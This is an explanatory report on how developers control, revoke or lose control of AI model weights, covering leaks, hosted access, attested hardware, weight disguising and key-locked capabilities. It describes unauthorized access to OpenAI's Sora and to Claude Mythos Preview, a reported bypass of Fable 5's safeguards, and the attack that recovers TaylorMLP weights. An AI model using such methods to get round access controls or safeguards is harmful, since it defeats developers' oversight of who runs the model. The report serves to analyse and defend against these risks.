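If Techyon's account is right, Meta got what it wanted from the project without a lawsuit. Small projects may comply even when the law is uncertain, because they cannot afford to test it in court. But the project could remove only its own uploads. It also put a copy of its software on a German hosting site and began working on ways to keep its models available without relying on any single provider. Meta's notice may have made later removals harder.

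### Who stops using a leaked model

Suppression can work well against businesses. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm Cooley, notes that even openly published models may have licences that restrict commercial use or the training of competing models. A company that checks for such terms is unlikely to build a product on weights it has no licence to use. It has assets to lose, and its customers and investors may ask where the model came from.

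People who shared LLaMA expected Meta to treat businesses differently. Presser told readers not to be surprised if they heard from Facebook's lawyers after using the weights to start a paid service. He also noted that Nvidia had released an image generator, StyleGAN, on similar non-commercial terms and had not seemed to mind when the art website Artbreeder used it. The threat of legal action deters companies only if they think the developer might sue.

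Takedowns can also put off casual users, who then have to find a torrent, check that the files are genuine and do without the instructions that made LLaMA easy to run. If some of them give up, fewer people may improve the model or make versions for cheaper computers.

How useful suppression is depends on why the developer restricted the model. If it wanted to protect its sales, suppression achieves much of that goal, because a company with a legal department will probably stay away from the leaked copy. Suppression works less well if the developer feared criminal use, because a criminal group planning a fraud already expects to break the law and needs to find the file only once.

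## Giving partners access that can be withdrawn

A developer that keeps its model's weights on its own machines has no outside copies to track down. Partners can still let outsiders use the model, but only by sharing a way into the service, such as a password or an access key. Outsiders have gained unauthorized access to models hosted this way at least twice, and both times the developer still had the model and could cut off the access.

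### Three hours of open access to Sora

On 26 November 2024, a group of artists opened Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, to the public. OpenAI had given them early access through an API for testing. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, reported that they were protesting what they considered exploitative treatment of testers.

The artists built a web page on Hugging Face that passed visitors' requests to OpenAI using the testers' authentication tokens, codes that identify an approved account to a server. According to TechCrunch, anyone could type a short description and get a 10-second video.

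The page worked for about three hours. TechCrunch found that it had stopped working by 12:01 p.m. Eastern time and guessed that OpenAI, Hugging Face or both had revoked access. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* dates the shutdown to Wednesday morning, but The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) seems to have reported it in an update on Tuesday. OpenAI apparently suspended all the early testers, including those not involved in the protest.

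Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Sora was leaked in protest over allegations of ‘art washing’* notes that several users had by then posted their videos on social media. OpenAI could stop people from making new videos but could not take back the ones they had saved. Even so, the outcome was very different from that of the miqu leak, where people were still running versions of the model more than two years later.

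### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is unusually good at finding flaws in software. In April 2026, Anthropic offered it to about 40 companies so that they could fix their own products before attackers had anything similar. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had also been using it since the day Anthropic announced the limited release. The forum users supported their account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

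The group did not need to break into any of the 40 companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member worked for a contractor to Anthropic and already had some access. The group then guessed where the model was located online, using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps AI companies with training. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". None of these reports says that the group obtained the weights.

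The group could still use the model when Bloomberg published its report on 21 April, so its access had lasted from launch day until at least then. The National CIO Review's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic’s Mythos AI System* noted that Anthropic had not confirmed the duration, and the company does not appear to have since said when or how the access ended. Anthropic could have ended it by cancelling the contractor's credentials or moving the model, but there is no public account of either.

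The Sora testers announced what they had done, so OpenAI could react within hours. The Mythos group kept quiet, and Anthropic's statement suggests that Anthropic learned of the problem from the press. Unapproved access lasts until the developer notices it and acts. Monitoring every request helps only if something about the requests looks wrong. The Mythos group reportedly avoided cyberattacks, and their requests came through a vendor whose staff Anthropic expected to be making requests.

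David Lindner, the security chief who had called such a leak nearly inevitable, told Fortune that if members of a random forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence for this guess. If he was right, and the intruders had only hosted access, Anthropic could still have revoked it.

### Withdrawing two models from everyone

Anthropic had already shown that it could remove a single partner. In spring 2026, it revoked a telecommunications company's access to Mythos after US officials became concerned about the company's alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A press article reposted by Rep. Liccardo's office describes the company as South Korean. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said it had threatened Anthropic with export controls over the matter, while a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had acted without any such threat.

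A much larger withdrawal followed. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own staff, from using either model. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer because it could not reliably check nationality in real time (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Both were off by the next evening, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had deployed the public model to hundreds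 of millions of people.

The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, adds that officials were reportedly also worried about unauthorised Chinese access. Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model" over a finding it considered minor, and argued that weaker models could find the same software flaws. Unless somebody had secretly stolen the weights, nobody outside the company could run either model, so the recall was complete.

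Anthropic restored access in stages. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back after government approval on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

The company used the interval to change the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Every user received the new safeguard at once, whereas holders of downloaded weights could have declined it.

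The order was also easier to carry out because a company subject to US law controlled access to the model. Developers lose this control once they publish weights, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

The power to withdraw a model also harms partners who have done nothing wrong. The order did not cover the older Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had by then extended to roughly 200 organisations. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, found that the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept their access to it, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost it. Constantin concluded that the export rule, not merit, decided who kept access. A partner that depends on a hosted model can lose it in an afternoon because of a dispute it has no part in. Conner (2026), in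 *The Many Open Questions*, describes the US arrangements as a de facto licensing system whose framework the government has not published, so partners cannot easily predict the next interruption.

### What remains after access ends

Someone who loses access to a hosted model keeps whatever they already got from it. Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and those fixes did not depend on continued access. An intruder who had found one of the same vulnerabilities first could have kept the details and used them until Mozilla fixed it.

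A developer also cannot recall techniques. Someone who has worked out how to bypass a model's safeguards still knows how after losing their account, and may try the method on other models. The developer can still make the technique less useful on its own model, as Anthropic did with its new classifier.

Distillation is the hardest of these to contain, because the developer cannot switch off a student model trained on its model's answers. It can limit how many answers anyone collects. An account held to 100 tokens a second could produce at most about 121 million tokens in two weeks of nonstop use:

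100 × 86,400 seconds × 14 days ≈ 121 million

Someone with many accounts could collect far more, so the limit works only if the developer can tell that the accounts belong to the same user. A person who holds the weights faces no limit except the speed of their own hardware, and can use the original model instead of distilling it.

### Running the weights on a partner's premises

Some partners cannot send their data to a developer, such as a hospital that has to keep patient records in its own building. Anthropic required customers to let it retain their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse, and acknowledged that this hurt its relations with them.

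One possible compromise is to run the model on the partner's premises inside hardware that the partner owns but cannot look into. Engineers call this confidential computing. It depends on attestation, in which a chip proves to someone far away what software it is running. A scheme for sharing weights could work as follows:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes the information needed to check signatures made with it.
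2. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the partner. Anyone who copies this file gets only scrambled data.
3. When the partner starts the server, the chip calculates a short code from the software it has loaded. Changing the software would change the code. The chip signs the code and sends it to the developer.
4. The developer checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the code matches software it has approved. If both checks succeed, it sends a decryption key that only this chip can open.
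5. The chip decrypts the weights in protected memory, which the partner's administrators cannot read. The partner's staff send prompts and receive answers without the data leaving the building.
6. The approved software erases the key after a fixed period, say 24 hours, unless the developer renews it.

To withdraw access, the developer stops renewing the partner's 24-hour key, and the model stops running within a day. A shorter-lived key makes withdrawal faster, but a brief network failure could then interrupt the partner's work. The software also needs a clock that the partner cannot turn back, or the key may never expire.

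This arrangement would probably have stopped the employee who leaked miqu, since an encrypted copy would have been unusable without the key. The protection is weaker against an organisation that has the machine in its building and can spend months taking it apart. Researchers have broken several generations of protected hardware, in some cases by tampering with the connection between a processor and its memory. An attacker who extracts the weights even once can run them on ordinary machines without the key, so refusing to renew it no longer cuts off access.

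Cryptography could in principle remove the need to trust the hardware. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that let two parties run a model together while one keeps the weights secret and the other keeps the input secret. These methods have security proofs, but they take orders of magnitude more time and computation than running the model normally. A hundredfold slowdown would turn a five-second wait for an answer into more than eight minutes.

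### Disguising the weights

TaylorMLP, a scheme from 2024, is meant to hide a language model's original weights inside a file that users can run without special hardware. It replaces the weights in the model's MLP layers with the coefficients of a Taylor series, which approximates a complicated function by adding up simple terms. The disguised model takes up to eight times as long to run, so a developer could give away the slow version and reserve the fast one for authorised users.

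Yang and colleagues showed that the disguise does not work. Each original weight affects several of the published coefficients. Dividing one coefficient by another cancels out the weight and leaves an equation with a single unknown. A computer can solve this equation and then calculate the weight.

They tested this on six models from Meta's OPT and Llama 2 families, with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters. In every model, they recovered at least 99.76 percent of the disguised weights to within 1 percent of their true values. The largest model took under ten minutes on a computer without a graphics chip. Renting a similar machine for that long would cost about $0.22.

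Yang and colleagues point out that a developer who has released a model in a broken format may be unable to switch to another, since the exposed version is already out. They recommend that designers of such schemes define exactly what an attacker must not be able to do, prove that the scheme prevents it, and then invite people to attack it. TaylorMLP's designers had tested its accuracy and speed but had offered no proof of security. Even if TaylorMLP had not been broken, it would not have helped with recall, because anyone with the file could have kept running the slow version.

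### Locking one capability behind a key

Another approach is to publish a complete model but lock some of what it can do. In early versions, the model was trained to show a capability only when the prompt contained a password. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, who have proposed a different kind of lock, cite an experiment in which training on a small number of examples made a model reveal the locked capability without the password.

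*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a key rearranges the model. About 5 percent of the weights are in units that can change places with similar units in other layers, and the key lists which units to swap. The file runs as an ordinary model until someone applies the key, which gives it extra abilities by reordering the same weights.

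The developer has to build this in from the start, because shuffling the weights of a finished model ruins it. During the main training, the swappable units learn only from the rearranged version, so the public version learns to rely on the other 95 percent. The developer then trains the swappable units on private data, with a penalty for changing the public version's behaviour. Training the rearranged version at only one step in 20 adds about 5 percent to the computation required.

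El Feghali and colleagues tried the lock on models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. The keyed version of the larger model learned Spanish, while the public version's Spanish did not improve. The keyed version also learned to follow instructions, and its answers won more than 85 percent of comparisons judged by a stronger model, compared with about 15 percent for the public version. The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies and recalled all of them with the key and none without it.

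They then attacked the lock in three ways, using the biographies:

- **Training on some of the secrets.** An attacker who trained the public version on half of the biographies learned nothing about the other half, even after 100 passes through the data.
- **Using part of the key.** Recall stayed close to zero until the attacker had more than 90 percent of the key.
- **Looking for traces in the weights.** A simple test could partly identify which units the key rearranges, but not how to rearrange them.

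These results are encouraging, but the first test provides little evidence about dangerous skills. Invented biographies are unrelated to one another, so learning 200 of them doesn't help a model infer the rest. Skills are different, because an outsider could teach the public version Spanish by training it on Spanish text, without touching the lock. A developer that locks away knowledge of virology would have to find out how much training it would take to teach the model the same material again. El Feghali and colleagues also acknowledge that their models are small, that they have no formal proof of security, and that stronger attacks might use the traces in the weights.

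The key itself could leak too. By one estimate, the key for a model with 100 billion parameters would take up about 272 kilobytes, less than many phone photographs, so an employee could email it in seconds. Because the developer fixes the arrangement during training, everybody with the same level of access needs the same key. A leaked key would therefore not show who had leaked it. The developer could train a new model with a new key, but the old key would still unlock the old file.

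A developer could avoid this problem by publishing the file and running the unlocked version only on its own machines. It could then withdraw the extra capability as easily as it could withdraw any hosted model, unless someone worked out the key from the published weights.

The table compares who could switch off the model in each design.

| Design | What the partner holds | Who can switch the model off | How control could fail |
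|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | An account or access key | The developer, and any company that hosts the model for it | Someone steals the weights |
| Attested hardware | Encrypted weights on its own server | The developer, by not renewing the key, or the partner, by unplugging the server | Someone extracts the weights from the hardware |
| TaylorMLP | Disguised weights that run slowly | Only each holder | The developer has no control after release, and attackers can recover the fast version |
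| Locked capability, key shared with partners | The full file and the key | Only each holder | The key leaks, or someone recreates the capability |
| Locked capability, key kept by the developer | The full file without the key | The developer for the locked part, and only each holder for the rest | An attacker recovers the key or recreates the capability |

### Which research needs the weights

The senators who wrote to Meta in 2023 asked in what cases researchers needed the full model. Researchers probably did not need it for much of the work Meta had in mind. They can measure bias or false statements by sending a model thousands of questions and studying its answers. Hosted access is enough for this if the developer allows that many requests and keeps the same version available. An experiment on Fable 5 that started on 11 June 2026, for example, would have stopped the next day, and the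 model that returned in July had different safeguards.

Hosted fine-tuning is enough for many studies that change a model. Someone investigating how easily further training removes safeguards can run the training on the developer's machines, through a service like Thinking Machines' Tinker. The altered model can stay there, so the developer can delete it when the study ends. Researchers can use only the methods and amount of training that the service permits, and a developer may be reluctant to host experiments that could embarrass it.

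Research into how models work internally is harder to do remotely. Researchers record the numbers that pass between layers, change some of them, and see how the answer changes. A developer could let them submit a program that does this on the machines running the model and sends back only the results. The developer would have to limit what the program can export. If a layer only multiplies 8,192 inputs by its weights, anyone who can see its inputs and outputs for 8,192 sufficiently different examples can calculate every weight in that layer with ordinary algebra. Summaries and small samples reveal much less, but they also restrict what researchers can discover.

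Some projects need the weights themselves, such as designing new ways to compress a model, adapting it to unusual hardware or preserving it for later scientists to re-examine. Independent checks may also need them, since users of a hosted service have to trust that the developer is running the model it describes. Attested hardware could address that concern by proving which model is running.

Researchers who need a model's weights can often use a model other than the restricted one. Yang and colleagues broke TaylorMLP using models Meta had already shared, and El Feghali and colleagues trained their own small ones. Substitutes work less well when the question is about the restricted model itself, such as whether it has a hidden behaviour that its developer missed. The developer could invite researchers with such questions to work on its premises, on machines with no outside connection. That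 would be slower and would exclude people who cannot travel, but those who came could examine every weight without taking a copy home.

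## Judging what a leak changes and for how long

Copies of leaked weights can last indefinitely, but the effects of a leak may fade. People could still run versions of miqu in 2026, when far better models were free to download. A developer planning a gated release therefore has to estimate how much harm people could do with a leaked copy that they could not do without it, and how long they would otherwise have waited for an equally capable model.

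### What people did with LLaMA

The first results came within days of the LLaMA torrent in early March 2023. Presser, writing as shawwn, quoted a user who had the 65-billion-parameter model running on a single A100, a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, rented for $1.50 an hour. The model would not have fitted at two bytes per weight, so the user ran a quantized version at one byte per weight, or about 65 GB. The user reported that it could translate and write poems and working code at least as well as a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Presser was less impressed with the next size down, which seemed unable to identify Captain Picard.

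On 10 March, Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, published llama.cpp, a free program for running LLaMA on an ordinary computer. The program stored each weight in about four bits, which cut the smallest model to 4 GB and the 13-billion-parameter model to just under 8 GB. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) described running the smallest model on his laptop that night and the 13-billion-parameter model the next morning. According to Meta, the 13-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Willison had expected to wait a few more years to run a model of that class on his own hardware.

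Other people soon tried smaller machines. On 12 March, Artem Andreenko ran the smallest model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and the next day Anish Thite ran it on a Pixel 6 phone. Both devices were too slow for practical use. The Pi needed about 10 seconds per token and the phone 26, so a 100-token reply would have taken about 17 minutes on the Pi and 43 on the phone.

Willison considered LLaMA's biggest weakness to be that Meta had not trained it to follow instructions, so it merely continued whatever text it received. A Stanford team fixed this within three weeks of Meta's announcement. To make *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), the team had an OpenAI model write 52,000 instructions with answers, for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on these examples for three hours on eight A100s, for less than $100. In a blind comparison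 with the OpenAI model, Alpaca won 90 times and lost 89. The judges were the five students who had helped to make it, and the team acknowledged that the test was limited.

### Which of this needed the leak

Meta had intended researchers to have LLaMA, so some of this work would have happened without the leak. Alpaca is probably an example. Taori and colleagues do not say how they obtained the weights, but they were at Stanford, which was the kind of applicant Meta wanted. They also followed the non-commercial licence and asked Meta for guidance before releasing their own weights, which people using a leaked copy would have been unlikely to do.

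The leak let more people use Alpaca. According to the European Open Source AI Index, the team published Alpaca's weights only as a "diff", a file of differences from LLaMA's weights. If a weight was 0.0210 in LLaMA and 0.0213 in Alpaca, the diff would contain 0.0003. Anyone who wanted to use Alpaca therefore needed LLaMA's weights to add the diff to. Approved researchers had them, and by then so did anyone who had downloaded the torrent.

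Gerganov's program contains no weights, and he started the library it is built on in September 2022, before Meta announced LLaMA. He could have written the program with an approved copy of LLaMA. Without the leak, though, only approved researchers could have used it with LLaMA, and it would probably have spread more slowly. It is unclear where Gerganov, Willison and the people who ran it on the Pi and the phone got their weights.

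llama.cpp may have mattered more in the long run than the leaked weights. Gerganov and other volunteers extended it to models from many developers and were still updating it in November 2026. Anyone with leaked weights today can often use tools that did not exist when LLaMA leaked, so a small enough new model could be running on ordinary computers even sooner after a leak.

### The harm on record

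In March 2023, Willison listed spam, automated romance scams, hate speech, disinformation and automated radicalisation as ways people could misuse a language model run on their own machines. He worried most about radicalisation. The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* that many experts expected an explosion of misuse. They were more sceptical themselves, because models only slightly weaker than LLaMA, such as GPT-J, had been available for years and disinformation was already very cheap to produce. They thought personalised, persuasive conversation was probably the bigger danger. They also pointed to research in which people got round the filters on hosted models, so restricting access to LLaMA would not have kept such tools from criminals.

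Presser made a similar argument, writing that people had said the same about the largest GPT-2 model in 2019 and that four years later it had caused no wide-scale harm.

The worst fears about LLaMA do not seem to have come true. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate imagery was well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remained limited. Nobody appears to have traced a major harm to the leaked LLaMA weights. This is only weak evidence that they caused none, because it is rarely possible to tell which model wrote a text, and competent criminals avoid attention. But it does count against a large surge in misuse, which would have been hard to miss.

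The record of abuse is clearer for Stable Diffusion. The AI Incident Database entry on sexual deepfakes of celebrities describes actual abuse of the model, which had reportedly leaked before its release. The official release a few days later did not undo the harm to the people in the pictures. But the leak extended the period in which people could misuse the model by only those few days.

Much more abuse of this kind has involved models that developers published deliberately. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfakes on Demand* summarises a study of thousands of image models, including variants of Stable Diffusion, shared on Hugging Face and Civitai. Of the models made for deepfakes, 96 percent targeted women. Making these models took few examples and little computing power. Most of this would have happened without the original leak.

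### Until the public has an equal model

The argument for treating a leak as temporary is that its effect depends on what else people can download. A leaked model gives a criminal something new only while it is better for their purpose than anything already public. Once an equally capable model is free to download, deleting every leaked copy would achieve little.

Meta itself released a replacement for LLaMA, Llama 2, about four and a half months after the leak. The leak therefore brought public access to a model of this quality forward by roughly that long at most, unless it also hastened the release of Llama 2.

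Several organisations measure how far open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to when the weights of an open model with the same score became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and the gap had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

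The research organisation Epoch AI compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January, up from its October 2025 estimate of three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at about 4.4 months, based instead on the length of tasks that models can complete.

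Government testers have found longer gaps on some measures. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 comparable overall to a closed model from six months earlier, and comparable in hacking ability to one from four months earlier.

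Hacking ability matters especially here because it is one reason developers restrict access. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 in two ways. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gave the second result less weight because it came from fewer tests. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar gap for GLM-5.3.

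| Measured by | Date in 2026 | Ability | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch, reporting CAISI | April | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | July | General | About 6 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General | About 3 months |

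A reasonable range for planning is therefore three to eight months, but several things could put a particular model outside it.

Two models can score the same without being equally useful. DeepSeek-R1 was only 130 days behind at its release by Raschka's measure, but *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used it for economically valuable work. The paper considers newer open models such as Kimi K3 capable of many of the tasks that made closed models profitable. However, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models.

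The estimates also count from the date a closed model becomes publicly available. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If such a model leaked before its launch, the public would gain more months of early access than the table suggests.

More fundamentally, the estimates cover only models that developers were willing to publish. If a model is dangerous enough, every developer with an equivalent may restrict it, or governments may forbid its publication. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against one. If the ban had gone ahead, a leaked model could have remained the best one available to criminals for years. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability seen in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

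### How a leading model ages

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which leaked a day before its public release in July 2024, shows how quickly a leading model falls behind. According to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*, it ranked second of the 67 models Epoch tracked at the time. It now ranks joint 169th of 248, and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is 128, while the record is 173. For comparison, OpenAI took more than eight months to gain about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

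Whether a leak still matters depends more on the best publicly available model than on the record score. By April 2026, anyone could download Kimi K2.6, which scored about 152. Someone who had secretly kept a copy of Llama 3.1 405B for 21 months would by then have had a model that scored 24 points lower.

A model falls behind faster in some skills than in others. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 405B scores 85 percent, close to the best result of 88. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scores 8 percent, while the best model scores 93. The MMLU scores may be close partly because the test leaves little room for improvement, but the Cybench results show a real difference. A copy of this model would now be of little interest to a hacker, although it would still answer general knowledge questions well.

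A model keeps its abilities as it ages, so one that could help someone make a weapon in 2024 still can. A better public model only means that people could get the same help without the leak.

### A rough calculation

The argument so far leads to a simple formula. Let m be the number of months by which a leak brings public access forward, and h the extra harm that people do in each of those months. Then:

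added harm ≈ m × h

Suppose that criminals with a leaked model steal $2 million a month more than they could with public models. If an equally capable public model arrives four months after the leak, the leak adds about $8 million in losses. Over the three- to eight-month range, the added losses are between $6 million and $16 million. These dollar amounts are invented because nobody has good figures for h.

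The timing of the leak matters too. If open models take six months to match a new model, and the model leaks at four months old, as miqu did, the leak brings access forward by only two months and adds $4 million. This is another reason to value a gate even if it only delays a leak.

The formula treats every month as equally harmful, but people may need time to learn what a leaked model can do, and rival models usually catch up gradually. If the extra losses started at $2 million a month and fell steadily to zero over four months, the total would be $4 million instead of $8 million.

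For Stable Diffusion, m was about five days, or a sixth of a month, if the dates are right. If the model's public availability led to 600 abusive images a month, the leak would have added about 100. The formula does not measure how much each image mattered to the person in it.

#### One catastrophic use

A single catastrophic use changes the calculation completely. Let c be the chance of such an event in each extra month, and C the damage it would do. The expected harm becomes:

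added harm ≈ m × (h + c × C)

Suppose the monthly chance of a catastrophe, c, is one in a thousand and the harm it would cause, C, is $50 billion. This risk adds $50 million to each month's expected harm, which raises the four-month total from $8 million to $208 million. If c is one in 100,000, the total is $10 million. Past leaks cannot show which value of c is right, because a catastrophe within four months would be unlikely under either.

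An average is also a poor description of an event that either happens or does not. If the event happens in the first week, an equally capable public model that arrives four months later does not help the victims. The developer of a model that could enable such an event should not take much comfort from a short gap.

#### Defenders who need the time

AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before attackers get similar ones. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview served this purpose.

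In a hypothetical case, a restricted model can find 400 flaws in widely used software. Defenders fix 100 of them a month, and an equally capable open model appears after four months. Attackers who have the model exploit 5 percent of the unfixed flaws each month. Without a leak, defenders fix the last flaws just as the open model appears. The table shows the result of a leak at different points, based on the number of unfixed flaws at the start of each month.

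| Leak comes this long before the open model | Unfixed flaws at the start of each remaining month | Attacks added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100 | 5 |
| 2 months | 200, 100 | 15 |
| 3 months | 300, 200, 100 | 30 |
| 4 months | 400, 300, 200, 100 | 50 |

A leak four months early does ten times as much damage as a leak one month early, because defenders have fixed the least in the first months. Assuming a constant harm per month would make it only four times as much.

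Both cases are worse if defenders are slow. If they fixed only 50 flaws a month, attackers would make 25 attacks after the open model appeared even without a leak, and a leak at the start would add 65 more. AISI measured gaps of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so by its estimates defenders have recently had less time than before.

### Hardware and licences

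The largest models are difficult to run, which limits who can exploit a leak. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Park, 2026, *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*). At half a byte per weight, it would take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 of the chips on which one user ran the largest LLaMA. At the same price of $1.50 an hour each, renting them would cost $27 an hour. The real bill would be higher, because the chips need fast connections to one another and spare memory for their calculations. That expense would deter many hobbyists but not an organised criminal group.

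Most people who use a large public model pay a company to run it. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run of its simulated network attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 at the developer's advertised prices and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models they resembled. A well-known hosting company would be less likely to offer a leaked model, although Featherless did offer a version of miqu. A very large leaked model could therefore be harder to use than a public model of the same size.

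Licences also limit use, but mainly by people who respect them. In March 2023, Willison predicted that unless Meta relaxed its terms, LLaMA would end up as proof that such models could run at home rather than as something people would build on. Meta allowed many commercial uses of Llama 2 that July, so his prediction was tested for only four months.

This caution among law-abiding users can make a leak worse than a public release of the same model. A bank's security team will probably refuse to run stolen weights to look for flaws in the bank's software, but the people attacking the bank won't hesitate to use them. After a public release, both sides could use the model. A developer that estimates h from the record of published models may therefore set it too low for a leak.

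Neither limit restores the safeguards that a developer loses once others hold the weights.

### What people gain from a leak

A leak can also do good, so an estimate of its effect should subtract the monthly benefit from the monthly harm. Kapoor and colleagues consider access to weights essential for several kinds of research, including work on security and safety. They add that safety filters on hosted models can hinder researchers, and cite a project that needed an unfiltered model because it simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech. AISI has warned about open release, but it relies on open weights for some of its own safety research.

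Taori and colleagues argued for publishing Alpaca on similar grounds. Academics lacked easy access to a model close to OpenAI's, so they could not properly study why such models made things up or repeated stereotypes. The team admitted its cheap recipe would also help bad actors, but hoped that knowing about it would prompt others to work on defences. It later took down its public demonstration, partly because the content filters were inadequate.

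These are arguments for giving researchers weights, and a leak is a poor way to do that. The approved researchers already had LLaMA. Some of the many applicants Meta had not approved presumably gained from the leak, but a university might not let its staff publish work based on an unauthorized copy. Kapoor and colleagues also note that tracing a bias to its origin requires the training data as well as the weights, and a leak of weights does not include that data.

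Hobbyists probably gained the most. Presser wanted individuals to be able to experiment with the same tools as professional researchers. He accepted that this might become dangerous within the next ten years. He wrote that if someone asked him whether random people should experiment with nuclear weapons in their basements, he would answer, "No, but we're not there yet." His defence of the leak therefore depended on LLaMA being fairly weak, and it would not cover a model that its developer had restricted for good reason.

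The benefits of a leak are as temporary as its harms. Once Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, anyone who wanted to study a model like LLaMA could do so with Meta's permission.

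## Deciding whether gated weight access needs a joint decision

A developer that shares weights takes a risk on behalf of everyone a leak could harm, which is a reason to decide jointly with other developers or public bodies. The participants could require agreement before the first copy leaves the developer's machines, or only before the developer releases the weights publicly.

The later vote is useful only if the weights are still private by then. At the monthly leak risk of 0.1 percent per holder assumed earlier, a vote nine months into a gated release would probably come in time with four holders, but almost certainly too late with 668. A group can therefore learn from a small gated release before voting on publication. But sharing weights with hundreds of institutions will probably make them public, so the group has to vote before doing that.

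### What current rules require

None of the main laws or company policies on advanced AI requires a developer to get agreement from other developers, or from several public bodies, before sharing weights.

The European Union comes closest to regulating the first outside copy. Its AI Act applies to a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, once a company places it on the EU market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include, as an example of this, copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure for the first time. Free copies count too, but only if the company supplies them "in the course of a commercial activity", so whether a release to universities counts is open to argument. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines are not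 binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Offering a model through an API also places it on the market, and only the first supply counts as doing so. A company that already sells API access in the EU can therefore give the weights to a partner later without placing the model on the market again.

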